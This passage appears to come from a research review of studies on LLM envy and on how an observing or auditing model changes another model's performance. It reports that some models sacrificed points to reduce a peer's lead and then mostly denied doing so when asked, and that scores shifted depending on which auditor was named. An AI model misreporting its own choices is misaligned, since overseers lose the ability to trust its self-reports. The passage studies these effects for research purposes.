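Comparison with a better model could affect performance even if that model isn't watching. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) studied comparison with eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model chose one of four ways to award points to itself and a peer. It then learned that it was slightly or far ahead of or behind the peer, and could change its choice. Finally, it learned what the peer had supposedly chosen and could revise again.

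In one version, option A gave the model 5 points and the peer 7, while option B gave the model 4 and the peer 1. A model that maximizes its own points would choose A, while one that prioritizes being ahead would choose B. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that some models maximized their own points and others gave up points to reduce a peer's advantage. When asked directly, the models mostly denied doing this.

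Every model received a message about its standing, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have changed their choice simply because they had a second chance. One of the envy score's three components is also hard to interpret. The researchers say it measures how strongly a model favors its own points, but their formula gives 0 to a model that takes the most points for itself and 1 to a model that takes the fewest.

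The same study gave the models questionnaires adapted from research on human envy, with scenarios such as a peer getting a promotion for the same work. The answers show how models describe themselves in such situations. Neither the questionnaires nor the point game tested whether a model solves more or fewer problems after learning that a peer did better.

### Whether the observer's ability matters

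None of these six studies isolated the effect of a stronger observer on accuracy. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same silent observer as more capable than the weaker model in some prompts and less capable in others, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and compare accuracy. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo called their AI observer "advanced" but did not compare it with a less advanced one. Ramamoorthy and colleagues varied whether a peer was ahead but measured preferences rather than accuracy.

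Shehata and Li came closest, because they varied the name of the single auditor. The name sometimes mattered more than the averages suggest. With the conversation texts, Gemini scored 87% with no auditor, 95% when the auditor was GPT-5.4, 78% when it was Claude and 76% when it was another Gemini. These effects partly cancelled out, so the average of 83% is close to the score without an auditor.

Shehata and Li infer from such differences that Claude has the most "authority". But all three were leading commercial models, and the prompts did not rank them by ability, so the names could have affected Gemini through any association it had learned. They say that testing whether authority follows capability would require smaller models. The observed models were not weak either.

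These studies therefore don't test whether a weaker model performs better or worse merely because a stronger one is watching. The earlier experiments on titles and credentials don't resolve this either, because their experts and team leaders always gave an answer that the model could adopt.
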